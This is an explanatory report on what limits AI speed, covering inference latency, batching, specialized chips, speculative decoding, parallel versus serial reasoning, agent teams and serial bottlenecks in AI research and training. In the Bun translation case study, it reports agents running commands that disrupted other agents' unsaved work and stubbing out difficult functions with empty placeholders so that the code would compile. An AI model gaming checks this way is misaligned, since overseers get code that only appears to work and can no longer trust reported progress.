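Suppose a model has 200 GB of active weights and each chip can read 8 TB per second, like NVIDIA's B200. A single chip with enough memory would read the weights in 25 milliseconds and write 40 tokens per second. Eight chips could read them in about three milliseconds, but each would then have only part of every result, and the next matrix multiplication needs all of it. If the model has 50 layers with four such multiplications each, the chips must exchange results 200 times per token. At five microseconds per exchange, the exchanges take one millisecond per token.

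| Chips | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second | Speed-up from doubling the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | none | 40 | 1.9 times |
| 8 | 3.1 ms | 1 ms | 240 | 1.6 times |
| 64 | 0.4 ms | 1 ms | 720 | 1.2 times |
| 512 | 0.05 ms | 1 ms | 950 | 1.02 times |

Adding chips can't get this model past 1,000 tokens per second, because the exchanges alone take a millisecond for each token. The last column shows f from the speed explosion; f starts close to Yudkowsky's value of 2 and falls almost to 1.

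### When more chips make a model slower

Real exchanges take longer as more chips take part. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that each exchange involves about √N of the N chips, arranged in a ring, and that messages have to go around the ring twice. If h is the time a message takes to reach the next chip, then:

time per token = 2 × h × exchanges × (√N − 1) + weight bytes / (N × bandwidth)

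As N grows, reading takes less time and communication takes more, so speed peaks at a certain number of chips. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights and needs 320 exchanges per token. With 16-bit weights and h at one microsecond, the formula gives about 24 tokens per second on one H100 and 155 on eight. Speed peaks at 234 on 26 chips and falls to about 160 on a hundred. The real decline would be smaller because engineers would connect that many chips in a branching network instead of a ring. The chip maker Cerebras (2026) describes the same turning point, but it has an interest in doing so because it sells an alternative to GPUs.

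Better chips of the same kind raise the maximum speed slowly. By Erdil's formula, doubling memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20%, because communication doesn't get faster. A more detailed version of his model puts the top speed of Llama 3 70B, with 8-bit weights, at 105 tokens per second on V100s (2017) and 152 on H100s (2022). An H100 performs about eight times as many 16-bit operations per second as a V100, which is three doublings, so each doubling raised the top speed by about 13%. If f is 1.13, all the doublings in the speed explosion would take about 17 years.

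That estimate is for one model on one company's GPUs. It leaves out hardware built for speed and models designed to run faster.

### Serving many users at once

Providers rarely give one user a whole machine. They use batching, running many users' texts through the model in the same pass so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. In the simplest case, an H100 with 16-bit weights could serve about 295 users this way without slowing any of them down.

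In practice, users do slow one another down, mainly because of the text each has already exchanged with the model. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token and rereads them for each new token it writes. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, which has 244 GB of weights, has to read 36 GB of these results per token when the text is 100,000 tokens long. Users share the weights but not these results, so with seven such users the chips read more stored results than weights.

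Mixture-of-experts models lose some of their advantage too, because different users need different experts. If a model uses one in 32 of its experts for each token, a batch of 64 users will need about 87% of the experts on average. The chips also have to exchange more data for a larger batch.

Suppose the eight-chip machine above serves users who each have 5 GB of stored results.

| Users | Data to read per token | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
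|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 GB | 240 | 240 |
| 64 | 520 GB | 110 | 7,000 |

Batching raises throughput 29-fold here and reduces each user's speed by more than half. A provider can therefore sell the same model at different speeds by changing the batch size. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares this to choosing between running a bus and a Ferrari.

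The fastest settings are very expensive. Erdil estimates that eight H100s can serve Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's larger model, to 58 users at 61 tokens per second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. The highest speed is 122 tokens per second, which takes 48 H100s serving a single user. At the $2 per chip-hour that Erdil assumes, those tokens would cost about $220 per million. Doubling the speed would multiply the cost by almost 170. A provider could avoid most of that increase by serving several users at once and accepting a slightly lower speed.

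Newer hardware has lowered the cost of serving users at high speeds more than it has raised the maximum speed. Xie and colleagues report that NVIDIA's GB300 system, which links 72 GPUs, has 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 100 times the throughput when each gets 120.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

Some companies build chips that store the weights in SRAM, the fast memory that other chips use for caches. Cerebras makes the largest. Chip factories normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras uses nearly the whole wafer as a single chip. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 cores, with 44 GB of memory spread among them and a total memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, about 2,600 times that of a B200.

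The model in the earlier example would fit on five wafers. Cerebras divides models by layer, so each wafer handles its own layers and passes the results to the next. This needs only a few exchanges between wafers per token. The wafers work on a given token one after another, but reading all 200 GB would still take less than ten microseconds in total, compared with 25 milliseconds on one B200. While one wafer works on that token, the others can serve different users.

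If memory were the only limit, such a system could write 100,000 tokens per second. The fastest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs on these wafers at up to 750 tokens per second, or one every 1.3 milliseconds. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, but unless it has far more active weights than the example, reading the weights takes only a small part of that time. Most of the rest presumably goes to moving results across and between wafers and starting each calculation. Erdil found a similar gap with Groq's chips, which also use SRAM. They had about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100 but wrote tokens only two to three times as fast as the best NVIDIA-based service.

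SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, which makes it expensive. One NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 GB of memory, more than six times as much as a wafer. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would need 37 wafers but only six of these GPUs. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one wafer system cost about $450,000, so the parts for 37 would cost almost $17 million. They also consider the 150 GB per second connections between wafers the design's weakest point.

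GPUs process a user's question well because the whole question can go through the model in parallel. Cerebras has announced a joint system with NVIDIA in which GPUs process the question and its wafers generate the answer.

Engineers could go further and build the weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip wouldn't need to fetch them. But the chip could then run only the model it was made for. An AI that found better weights for itself would have to wait months for a factory to make new chips before it could run those weights at full speed.

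### Getting more text from each pass

Speculative decoding lets a model write several tokens in one pass. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, as it can with the tokens of a user's question, because they are already written. If the large model assigns a drafted token probability p and the small model assigned it q, the program accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement for the rejected token, using probabilities that correct for the small model's errors. The finished text has exactly the same probability distribution as text written by the large model alone.

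Erdil gives a formula for the gain. If the small model drafts k tokens and each has a probability a of being accepted:

average number of tokens per pass = (1 − aᵏ) / (1 − a)

For five drafted tokens and an 80% acceptance rate, this comes to an average of 3.4 tokens per round. If the large model needs ten milliseconds per pass and the small model needs one millisecond, a round takes 15 milliseconds, or 4.5 per token, which is 2.2 times as fast as the large model alone. At a 50% acceptance rate, the speedup falls to 1.3 times. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models, and expects speculative decoding to about double the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost. As with other kinds of guessing, the gain is probably smallest for the most difficult reasoning.

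Developers can also make the model smaller. By Erdil's rule of thumb, the top speed of a model that uses all its weights for every token falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with a quarter of the weights can run about twice as fast. Google's PaLM models fit the rule well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

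The number of layers affects speed more than their width does, because each layer adds exchanges between chips that must happen in sequence. PaLM runs the two main parts of each layer side by side, which can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two. But a model with fewer steps per token does less serial computation before producing each token. It may need a longer chain of thought to compensate, which would cancel some of the gain in speed.

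Diffusion language models can improve many tokens in each pass, rather than writing one token at a time. In June 2026, Mercury 2, a diffusion model from Inception, was the fastest of 87 models in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), at 1,075 tokens per second, based on data from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis.

### Speeds and prices in 2026

Most leading models generate 40 to 80 tokens per second at standard prices. Paid fast modes increase this speed moderately, and specialized hardware increases it much more.

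| Model and service | Date | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | May 2026 | about 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | May 2026 | about 70, down from over 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | August 2026 | about 54 |
| Claude Fable 5, standard | August 2026 | about 68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | August 2026 | over 80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | June 2026 | 222 |
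| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | August 2026 | up to 750 |
| Mercury 2 | June 2026 | 1,075 |

Xie and colleagues measured the Opus speeds with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. The figure of 750 comes from OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), which describes it as up to 14 times the standard speed, implying about 54 for the standard service. The speed of Fable 5 is derived from *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), in which Joyce Er of Cerebras calculates that Ultrafast writes 11 times as fast as Fable 5. Both derived speeds are approximate because "up to" figures are maximums.

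The premium for speed has fallen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that Anthropic charged up to six times the standard price for Claude Opus 4.6 in fast mode and promised 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also lists up to 2.5 times the speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, at $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard price of $20 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For Anthropic's newer models, its *Fast mode* lists $40 for Opus 5.5 and $80 for Fable 5.2, again for up to 2.5 times the speed.

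These prices are a poor guide to the cost of providing speed, because they also reflect how much customers will pay. Xie and colleagues suspect that fast mode for Opus 4.6 had the highest profit margin of anything Anthropic sold. Their firm spent 80% of its AI budget on fast mode in April 2026, and many of its engineers refused to switch to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode.

### Why tokens per second don't measure thinking speed

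A person speaks at about 150 words per minute and reads silently at about 240. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so these rates are roughly 3 and 5 tokens per second. At its standard speed, GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 16 times as fast as a person speaks and ten times as fast as a person reads. On Ultrafast, it writes up to 225 times as fast as a person speaks. If thinking sped up by the same factor, the model could do a 2,000-hour year of work in nine hours.

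But people do much of their thinking without words, like the chess player in the previous section, while a model may write thousands of tokens to reach a similar decision. Models also vary widely in how many tokens they use. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored the same overall on its tests, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. At 60 tokens per second, Astra would finish in seven and a half minutes and Fable in almost 22.

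Tokens also differ in size between models. According to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Opus 4.7 Fast Mode Guide*, Opus 4.7 divides text in a new way that can produce up to 35% more tokens from the same input. Two models that generate the same number of tokens per second may therefore produce different numbers of words.

The number of serial steps per token also varies. A standard model without speculative decoding makes 1,000 passes in sequence to write 1,000 tokens. A diffusion model that writes the same text in 32 passes may finish much sooner, but it can build on earlier results far fewer times.

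Published speeds usually leave out the wait before an answer begins. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* counts only the tokens that arrive after the first part of the response. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* finds that this wait grows with the length of the input, even with the models' reasoning switched off. In two GPT-5.6 models, each equal addition to the input adds a longer delay than the one before.

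The time a model takes to finish a task is a better measure of speed than its token rate, and it improves less. In Er's test, GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic problems, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Ultrafast wrote tokens 11 times as fast but finished only seven times as fast, perhaps partly because the two models used different numbers of tokens.

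Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with itself avoids that problem. Cerebras gave the standard and Ultrafast versions the same sample of professional tasks, such as legal and engineering documents, and Ultrafast finished them 5.6 times as fast. If it wrote tokens 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time went to work that faster writing doesn't speed up, such as running programs and waiting for data. In that case, even a model that wrote instantly would finish these tasks only about nine times as fast as the standard version.

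## Can many parallel attempts replace one long line of reasoning?

Extra chips can run more copies of a model even when they can no longer make one copy faster. There are therefore two ways to use more computation on a question. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of thought, in which each step can build on the ones before. In parallel scaling, it makes many independent attempts, and a vote, a checker or another model turns them into one answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that some systems mix the two by scoring unfinished attempts and continuing only the promising ones.

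Ten chains of 10,000 tokens contain as much text as one chain of 100,000, but with enough chips to run them in parallel, they finish in about a tenth of the time. If the short chains always led to equally good answers, parallel hardware could fully replace serial speed.

### The arithmetic of independent attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

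With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 63%. Suppose each attempt takes an hour, and a perfect checker recognises a success immediately. If all the copies start again whenever they all fail, the average wait for a success is:

| Copies | Chance of success in the first hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 hours |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5 hours |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1 hour |

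If each one-hour attempt has a 1% chance of success, running ten copies in parallel cuts the average wait almost tenfold. But no number of copies can cut it more than a hundredfold, because a successful attempt still takes an hour. In general, the limit is 1/p, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

By this formula, parallel attempts work less well for long chains of reasoning. If an attempt must make 20 correct choices in a row, each with a 50% chance, it succeeds about once in a million tries. A reasoner that notices each mistake and goes back needs two tries per choice on average, or 40 for all 20. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a similar pattern in practice, where each further problem often takes exponentially more computation after parallel attempts have solved the easy ones.

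### Somebody has to recognise the right answer

A correct attempt is useful only if the system can pick it out. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of attempts are correct, about half of the accepted answers are right. If only one attempt in 10,000 is correct, 99% of the accepted answers are wrong, and making more attempts doesn't change that proportion.

Programming tasks often come with a good way to check answers. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models 100 programming tasks with a few sample inputs and outputs. Each model wrote three programs per task, and at least one was correct in 457 of the 500 cases. Choosing the program that passed the most samples gave 453 correct submissions. Asking the model that wrote the programs to choose gave only 376, mainly because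 it often failed to return a usable choice. Submitting the first program in those cases would have raised the total to 437.

Without a checker, a system can choose an answer by a vote among many copies of a model, but the vote converges on the model's most common answer. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a large enough vote will almost certainly be wrong.

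*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30 copies. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, virtually all of them would have had at least one correct answer from 30 copies. Only 54.4% did, because the copies tended to fail on the same problems. Voting gained almost nothing, with five copies scoring 34.1%.

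Letting the copies read one another's answers and revise their own helped much more. After two rounds of revision, teams of five reached 61.9%. But the improvement was the same with one teammate as with 29, which suggests that most of it came from the extra steps and not the extra copies. Most of the models had to give their first answer before explaining their reasoning, and could reason before answering only when they revised, so the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of extra steps.

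Statisticians measure the effect of shared errors by converting a team into an equivalent number of independent members. If ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors, then:

effective number of members = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors in n estimates have a correlation of ρ, the estimates are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, however large n becomes. For rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 estimates from one model were worth only about 1.1 to 1.3 independent ones. Using different models raised this only to 1.65, because their errors still had a correlation of 0.59.

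Different models share mistakes on factual questions too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models.

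### One long chain or many short ones?

In early comparisons at equal computation, neither parallel attempts nor sequential revision was always better. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the best mix of revision and fresh attempts depended on how hard the question was. Choosing the mix by difficulty could beat picking the best of many attempts, with as little as a quarter of the computation.

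*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, the method that the s1 experiments of January 2025 used to lengthen a model's chains of reasoning. Whenever the model would end its reasoning, the program blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait". Accuracy rose as the chains grew longer, but only up to a point.

Later results seem to conflict. *L1* (2025) found that voting was almost always worse than a longer chain with the same total number of tokens. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested small reasoning models on maths problems with a budget of 16,000 tokens, and found that parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than a single chain extended by adding "Wait". *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) also found that fresh attempts were more likely than repeated revisions to include a correct answer.

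The results probably differ because L1's developers trained it to control the length of its reasoning, while models in the other two experiments were told to continue after they had finished. A model that has already reached an answer may have little useful work left, and more reasoning can lead it to abandon a correct answer.

Longer chains of reasoning have a clear advantage when a task requires many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a 12-billion-parameter model on tasks that require carrying out a long series of steps accurately. At each turn, the model either wrote a chain of thought or used the same total number of tokens to give many immediate answers. Voting among the immediate answers improved accuracy slightly, but the chain of thought did far better.

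*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this advantage can become. In its puzzle, a model sees the links in two separate networks, listed in random order, and must work out which of two end points is connected to a starting point. At each junction, a short route and a long route lead to the next junction, and a third route is a dead end. The researchers trained some small transformers on the shortest routes and others on complete searches, including wrong turns.

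With five junctions, the models trained on complete searches always found a valid route, while those trained on shortest routes never did in a single attempt. The second group could not see far enough ahead to tell the routes apart, so they guessed. For d junctions, the chance of guessing the shortest route is:

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

| Junctions | Points on the shortest route | Most points a complete search visits | Short attempts for a 95% chance of success |
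|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 31 | about 140 |
| 5 | 16 | 51 | about 2,300 |
| 10 | 31 | 101 | about 2.4 million |

The complete search is at most about three times as long as the shortest route, but replacing it with short guesses takes four times as many guesses for each extra junction. Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same pattern in three larger reasoning models. Each model needed about a thousand tokens per attempt to do better than chance, and voting across attempts helped only above that length. Once attempts were long enough, adding more used computation better than lengthening them further.

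The puzzle is not inherently serial, though, because processors could share their results and combine them in pairs, as in the earlier cup game. They could then find a route of 1,000 links in about ten rounds. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially when no results are shared between them.

### Teams of agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often using tools such as a web browser. Agents in a team can divide a task and exchange results, but they may misunderstand one another or repeat work.

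*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. Each team as a whole had the same budget of thinking tokens as the single agent. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions. Teams that debated averaged 38.0%, and teams that worked on separate parts of the question averaged 34.2%. Tran and Kiela report that the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest.

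They explain this by noting that messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the full context does. That is true, but an agent with all the relevant information still has to work out what follows from it, and a team may be able to do that sooner. Comparing systems that use equal numbers of tokens doesn't measure this possible saving in time.

How well a task divides seems to matter more than the number of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models alone and in four kinds of team, with the same limit on total steps. In financial analysis, the average score rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for several agents with a coordinator. The team could study different sources at the same time, while a single agent had to go through them in turn.

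By contrast, teams did worse than a single agent in a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each action changes what the player can do next. The single agent scored 56.8%, and the four kinds of team scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. In one example, a team assigned separate agents to look up a recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although only the crafting was needed. Results on four other sets of tasks were mixed, with generally smaller differences. The teams and the single agent had equal total budgets, so each team member had fewer steps than the single agent. A company with plenty of parallel hardware could give every member the full number, so teams might do better in practice.

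More hardware doesn't remove the need to coordinate. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each added a feature to the same program, and their changes could conflict. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent building both features. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better.

In *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that teams of agents can use more computation without making users wait much longer, and he expects very large numbers of agents to work productively in parallel. He acknowledges that dividing a complex task among agents is difficult, just as it is difficult for a manager to divide work among human engineers.

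### How 64 agents translated Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. In May 2026, its creator used Claude agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at standard prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the project's success.

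Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit. After a trial on three files, he set up about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections.

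Several features of the task made this possible:

- The old program specified what the new one had to do, so agents could translate most of its 1,448 files separately.
- The guide settled many decisions in advance that agents would otherwise have had to coordinate.
- Rust's compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the workflow grouped and shared out among the agents.
- Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, were in a third language and worked equally well on the old and new versions.

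Within minutes of the full run starting, some agents still ran commands that interfered with other agents' unsaved work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, agents made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, and he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. He spent much of the 11 days watching for problems like these. The tests also missed some mistakes, and the new version had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did). Sumner says the team has fixed them all.

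When AI agents rewrote Bun in Rust, the stages had to happen in order. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated the files in about two days and fixed the compiler errors in about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went to making the program run and pass its tests, which the agents couldn't start until the code compiled. By Amdahl's law, even instant translation would have shortened the project by only about two days.

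The agents wrote 690 million tokens. At Claude Fable 5's standard speed of about 68 tokens per second, one copy would have needed 117 days to write that many, so the 64 agents wrote as much as about 11 copies writing nonstop. They presumably spent the rest of their time reading code and waiting for tools or for one another. A single copy running at 750 tokens per second, the top speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, could also have written 690 million tokens in 11 days. For work that divides this well, many slow copies and one fast copy are roughly interchangeable.

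### Which tasks can use more copies?

The value of extra copies depends mainly on whether a task divides into parts and how easily somebody can check the results. For an artificial designer, these features also affect f, the gain in speed from doubling computing power, if the added hardware only runs more copies:

| Type of task | Example | Likely f |
|---|---|---|
| Divides into parts that agents can check separately | Translating Bun's files | Close to 2 until there are more agents than parts |
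| Doesn't divide, but has a reliable checker | Finding a program that passes a set of tests | Close to 2 until the number of copies approaches 1/p, then close to 1 |
| Has no reliable checker | Making a rough numerical estimate | Close to 1, because copies share errors |
| Has steps that depend on earlier results | Carrying out a long plan | Close to 1, unless copies can guess the results or share useful work |

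A task can sometimes move from one row to another. Thorough tests let a computer check a program that is hard to judge, and agreeing on a guide or an interface lets agents work separately on parts that would otherwise depend on one another. But someone must do that preparation first, and an original design may have no old program to copy and no existing tests to pass.

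## Which parts of AI research have to happen in sequence?

Agents could translate Bun quickly because the old program already defined what the new one should do. AI researchers usually don't know in advance what will work. They try something, look at the result and use it to decide what to try next. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) call this serial experimentation in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University. They explain that in many fields even the best experts can't reach an answer by thinking alone.

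### One round of research

Suppose a researcher has an idea for training a model on less data. She works out the details, writes the code, trains a small model with the change and compares it with a small model without it. After many such rounds, her company combines the ideas that worked in a full training run, which produces its next model. Faster thinking, more workers and more chips affect each stage differently:

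| Stage | Faster thinking | More workers | More chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Shortens it | Produce more ideas, but somebody has to choose among them | Little direct effect |
| Code | Shortens it, except for waiting on tests | Shorten it if the program divides into parts | Run more tests at once |
| Experiment | Hardly shortens it | Hardly shorten it | Run more experiments at once, and shorten each one up to a point |
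| Analysis | Shortens it | Can study different results at once | Little direct effect |
| Full training run | Hardly shortens it | Can fix faults sooner | Shorten it up to a point |

The last column leaves out chips that run AI researchers, because these count as workers or faster thinking.

Some of the work can easily be done in parallel. At the workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using AI tools to build about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Each environment can be built without waiting for the others.

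The experiments limit how much faster thinking can help. Suppose the idea takes two days, the code three, the experiment four and the analysis one. An AI that thinks ten times as fast would cut a ten-day round to 4.6 days, and one that thought instantly would still need four. If 30 rounds must follow one another before a 58-day training run, the whole project takes:

| Change | 30 rounds | Training run | Total |
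|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 days | 58 days | 358 days |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 138 days | 58 days | 196 days |
| Experiments and training also twice as fast | 78 days | 29 days | 107 days |

In real projects, researchers can write the next program while an experiment is running, and companies pursue many ideas at once. A fast thinker could also put more thought into each experiment and so need fewer rounds. But if only an experiment can show which idea to pursue next, that choice has to wait for the result.

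### Why training is a chain of updates

A training run also has a serial structure. In each update, the training program gives the model a batch of text and measures how well the model predicts each token. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect those errors, and adjusts all the weights slightly. The gradient for the next batch depends on the new weights, so the updates have to happen one after another, but chips can process the texts within a batch at the same time.

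A hypothetical training run on 30 trillion tokens, in batches of 60 million, needs 500,000 updates. If each update takes ten seconds, the run lasts 58 days. With twice as many chips, the company could process each batch in five seconds, or double the batch size and make half as many updates. Ideally, either change would cut the run to 29 days.

### Larger batches save less and less time

A batch is a sample of all the text the model could learn from, so its gradient is an estimate. A larger batch gives a better estimate, which lets the program take a larger step. But once the estimate is good enough, adding more text to the batch hardly improves the step.

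Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe a formula that McCandlish and colleagues conjectured in 2018. If B is the batch size, n is a measure of how noisy the gradient is, and M is the progress from one update with an unlimited batch, then:

progress per update = M / (1 + n/B)

The number of updates needed is therefore proportional to 1 + n/B. Suppose n is 60 million tokens in the invented run, and the number of chips grows with the batch so that each update still takes ten seconds:

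| Batch size | Updates | Total tokens | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 1.5 million | 18 trillion | 174 days |
| 60 million | 500,000 | 30 trillion | 58 days |
| 120 million | 375,000 | 45 trillion | 43 days |
| 240 million | 312,500 | 75 trillion | 36 days |
| 600 million | 275,000 | 165 trillion | 32 days |

Increasing the batch from 60 million to 600 million tokens requires ten times as many chips and cuts the time by less than half. The run takes at least 29 days, however large the batch, unless each update gets shorter.

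The critical batch size is the approximate point beyond which larger batches bring much smaller savings. McCandlish and colleagues set it equal to n, which is 60 million tokens here. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more updates than it would if doubling the batch always halved the number of updates. That definition gives a critical size of only 12 million tokens in this example.

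Zhang and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and counted the updates each needed to reach a given level of error. When the amount of data stayed the same, making the model ten times larger raised the critical batch size by only about 20%. When the data grew in proportion to the model, the critical batch size roughly tripled. It therefore depends much more on the amount of data than on the size of the model.

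*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a formula for D tokens of training data:

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

For 30 trillion tokens, this comes to about 49 million, though that figure is extrapolated from far smaller runs. Ten times as much data allows batches about three times as large, so the run needs about 3.4 times as many updates. If batches couldn't grow, the run would need ten times as many updates and take ten times as long, unless each update took less time.

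The best batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training two models from various saved points, using different batch sizes for two billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably increase the error. That size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. They then retrained a model with a billion weights, doubling the batch size twice during the run. It needed 43% fewer updates and ended with a slightly lower error. With enough chips to keep the time per update the same, that would make training about 1.75 times as fast.

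Merrill and colleagues also found that a common estimate of n was several orders of magnitude below the critical sizes they measured, so the formula is a poor way to predict the critical size from the noise alone. But Zhang and colleagues found that a curve of the same shape fitted their runs.

### Better update rules allow larger batches

Critical batch size also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the most common optimizer, scales the change to each weight separately, while two newer ones, Muon and SOAP, treat a matrix of weights as a whole. According to *Muon* (2025), Muon needs 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same error, and this advantage persists or grows as batches get larger.

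Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, tested the newer optimizers at NVIDIA on models with up to 72 billion weights. They report that both worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse as batches grew. They trained a model with 30 billion weights on three trillion tokens twice, once using AdamW with batches of 25 million tokens and once using Muon with batches that rose to 75 million. The Muon run needed roughly a third as many updates. It scored 74.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 73.4 for AdamW, and averaged 61.9 in coding, compared with 62.2.

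The larger batches made results somewhat worse. When trained using Muon, the same model scored 58.2 on a harder version of MMLU with batches of 25 million tokens, but only 55.6 with batches of 75 million. These were also mixture-of-experts models, which are easier to train with large batches. Each token in the 30-billion-weight model went to six of 128 experts, so an average expert received only about 3.5 million of the 75 million tokens in a batch. A model that used all its weights for every token might not train as well with such large batches.

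### How short can an update be?

Each update is itself a chain of steps, because results must pass through all the layers and corrections must then pass back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a model with 100 blocks of layers, each with two matrix multiplications in each direction, which makes 400 multiplications in sequence. They estimate that each multiplication takes at least nine microseconds, including communication between chips, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

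At that speed, the 500,000 updates in the invented run would take 30 minutes, so the need to do them in sequence explains very little of the run's 58 days. But to finish that quickly, the company would need about 2,800 times as many chips, even if the chips lost no efficiency. In practice, the chips would spend much of their time moving data.

The chain of updates matters more for larger runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the largest run that could finish in three months with batches of four million tokens and a training set of 20 tokens per weight. The model would have about 440 trillion weights and need 2.2 billion updates, which would fill the three months at 3.6 milliseconds each. The run would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations, and adding chips could not shorten it. They expected chips to start losing efficiency in much smaller runs, at around 2 × 10²⁸ operations, because of the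 time needed to move data.

Both figures are early estimates that the authors consider uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The latency limit grows with the square of the batch size, so raising the batch size from four million tokens to 60 million would raise the limit 225-fold. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted that optimizers that make fuller use of the structure of the errors would ever be practical for the largest models. The NVIDIA results make it more likely that such optimizers will be practical, though the results come from much smaller models.

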